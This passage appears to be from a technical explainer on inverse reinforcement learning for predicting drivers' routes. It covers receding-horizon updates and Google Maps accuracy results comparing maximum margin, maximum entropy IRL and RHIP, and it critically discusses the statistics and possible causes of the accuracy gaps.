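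$$\pi_H(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+V_{H-1}(s')-V_H(s)}{T}\Big).$$

To update the reward, the algorithm visits every state on the driver's route. From each one it computes two sets of expected features. One comes from following $\pi_H$ for $H$ steps and then the best path. The other comes from making the driver's own next turn, following $\pi_H$ for the remaining $H-1$ steps and then taking the best path. The update raises the weights of features that are more common in the second set and lowers those of features that are less common. (Because the algorithm uses the same $\pi_H$ at all $H$ steps, this is only approximately the gradient of the log-probability of the driver's turns when $H$ is finite and greater than 1.)

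With an unlimited horizon, the continuation after the driver's turn at one state cancels with the full prediction from the next state, leaving the demonstrated features minus the expected features from the origin, as in maximum entropy IRL. At $H=0$, terms cancel in a similar way, leaving the demonstrated features minus those of the best path. This matches maximum margin planning if the reward already includes the margin. At intermediate horizons, the terms don't cancel this way because the count of soft steps restarts at every state on the driver's route.

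For the three commuting routes at $w=(0.5,\,2)$ and $T=1$, the updates are:

| Horizon | Direction of update |
|---|---|
| $H=0$, no margin | (0, 0) |
| $H=0$, with the margin | (0, 1) |
| $H=1$ | (0.378, 0.119) |
| $H\ge2$ | (0.348, 0.078) |

The update at $H=1$ is already close to the maximum entropy IRL update. The margin update points in a different direction because it depends only on route C.

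### Results in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues tested the methods on 360,000 driving trips in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. They counted a prediction as correct only if the route with the highest learned reward matched the driver's route exactly. All methods therefore used hard planning for prediction, whatever planner they used in training.

The experiments used four kinds of reward. The first is a linear function of road features, and the second is a small neural network. The third gives every road segment its own reward, with a penalty on absolute values. The fourth and largest adds the network's output to these segment rewards. The table shows driving accuracy in per cent.

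| Reward | Maximum margin | Bayesian IRL ($H=1$) | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.44 | 45.24 | 45.21 | 45.52 |
| Neural network | 42.41 | 46.17 | 45.44 | 46.26 |
| Segment rewards | 48.53 | 49.00 | 49.22 | 49.26 |
| Network plus segment rewards | 46.82 | 49.88 | 50.07 | 50.30 |

Maximum entropy IRL beats maximum margin planning with every reward, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. On a separate set of trips by moped, scooter and similar vehicles, it leads by 1.7 to 2.7 points. With this many trips, the standard error of the difference between two methods is only about 0.12 points, so sampling variation can't explain these gaps.

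As in Pittsburgh, most of the improvement comes from letting drivers make noisy choices at each turn, which takes only one soft step ($H=1$). Planning softly all the way to the destination adds little. With the linear reward, going from the margin method to $H=1$ adds 2.8 points, and RHIP with its best horizon adds another 0.3. With the largest reward, the gains are 3.1 and 0.4 points.

RHIP has the highest accuracy in every row, though the evidence for its lead is weaker. With the largest reward, it beats the next-best method by 0.23 points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues report $p$-values of 0.051 and 0.122 and call both gains statistically significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue that their test is conservative because the methods predict the same trips and probably succeed on many of the same ones. But they tried horizons of 2,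 10 and 100, and the paper describes no test set beyond the evaluation trips. If they used those trips to choose the horizon, that would give RHIP a slight advantage.

The gain in speed is clearer. A horizon of 10, which gave the highest accuracy, trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Any finite horizon also avoids the diverging path sum that can make the maximum entropy loss infinite. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the options over the next stretch of road and only approximate the rest of the trip. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly.

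The form of the reward affected accuracy more than the choice of loss did. Replacing the linear reward with segment rewards raised the margin method's accuracy by 6.1 points, well above that of maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward. Segment rewards can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a usable road as private because it had a gate, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment.

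Barnes and colleagues then trained RHIP on the worldwide road network, using 1.4 years of processor time. RHIP predicted 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. They did not train the other IRL methods at this scale, so the worldwide result is evidence for the whole system rather than for any particular loss.

In the study, a better likelihood also didn't guarantee better routes. For maximum entropy IRL, switching from the linear reward to segment rewards raised accuracy from 45.2% to 49.2%, but the average negative log-likelihood worsened from 4.4 to 26.7 because the model with segment rewards gave very low probability to some of the routes drivers took. Segment rewards would therefore be the better choice for recommending a single route, but a poor choice for predicting how traffic divides among routes.

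### What explains the gap on routes

On language tasks, the hinge and the likelihood differ by a few tenths of a point at most, but on predicting drivers' routes, the likelihood does better by as much as several points. One explanation from the theory is that when no route has a majority, the hinge may not reward the most popular one, while the likelihood still can. Drivers disagree about routes, and 22 road features can't account for all their choices. In the language tasks, each labelled sentence has one correct answer, and a model with 1.3 million features can fit nearly all of the training sentences.

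The Google Maps results partly fit this explanation. The gap in driving accuracy shrinks from 2.8 points with a linear reward to 0.7 with segment rewards, which can fit the demonstrations much more closely. But adding the neural network to the segment rewards widens the gap to 3.3 points, as the margin method's accuracy falls from 48.5% to 46.8%. The combined reward can represent almost everything the segment rewards alone can, so this drop probably reflects a training problem or overfitting rather than an inability to describe drivers' choices.

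Training also worked poorly for the margin method with a linear reward. The method started close to the hand-tuned penalties, which predict 42.7% of driving routes correctly, and finished at 42.4%. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes (intersection over union) fell from 0.682 to 0.653. But on two-wheeler trips, the same method improved on the hand-tuned penalties by 2.1 points.

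The choice of margin may be partly responsible. Barnes and colleagues tried margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per segment, and temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 for maximum entropy IRL. If both are in the units of the reward, a 100-segment route that shares no segment with the driver's would have only 10 to 30 added to its score, which is roughly one temperature. A route that differs in just a few segments would have almost nothing added. The margin method would then behave much like the perceptron, which did worst on named-entity recognition. The margin method also had a fixed penalty on every segment that the other methods did not need.

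Without a softmax-margin entry, the study can't show whether the margin method lost accuracy because of the hard maximum, the size of the cost or the added penalty. The success of RHIP at $H=10$ isn't evidence for an intermediate temperature either, because the horizon only limits how many steps the planner treats softly. An experiment to test the temperature would have to fix the horizon and vary both $T$ and $c$. The scaling identity means it could instead fix $T=1$ and vary only the cost weight and the regularisation strength, as long as the grid includes large cost weights and very weak regularisation to approach the hinge.
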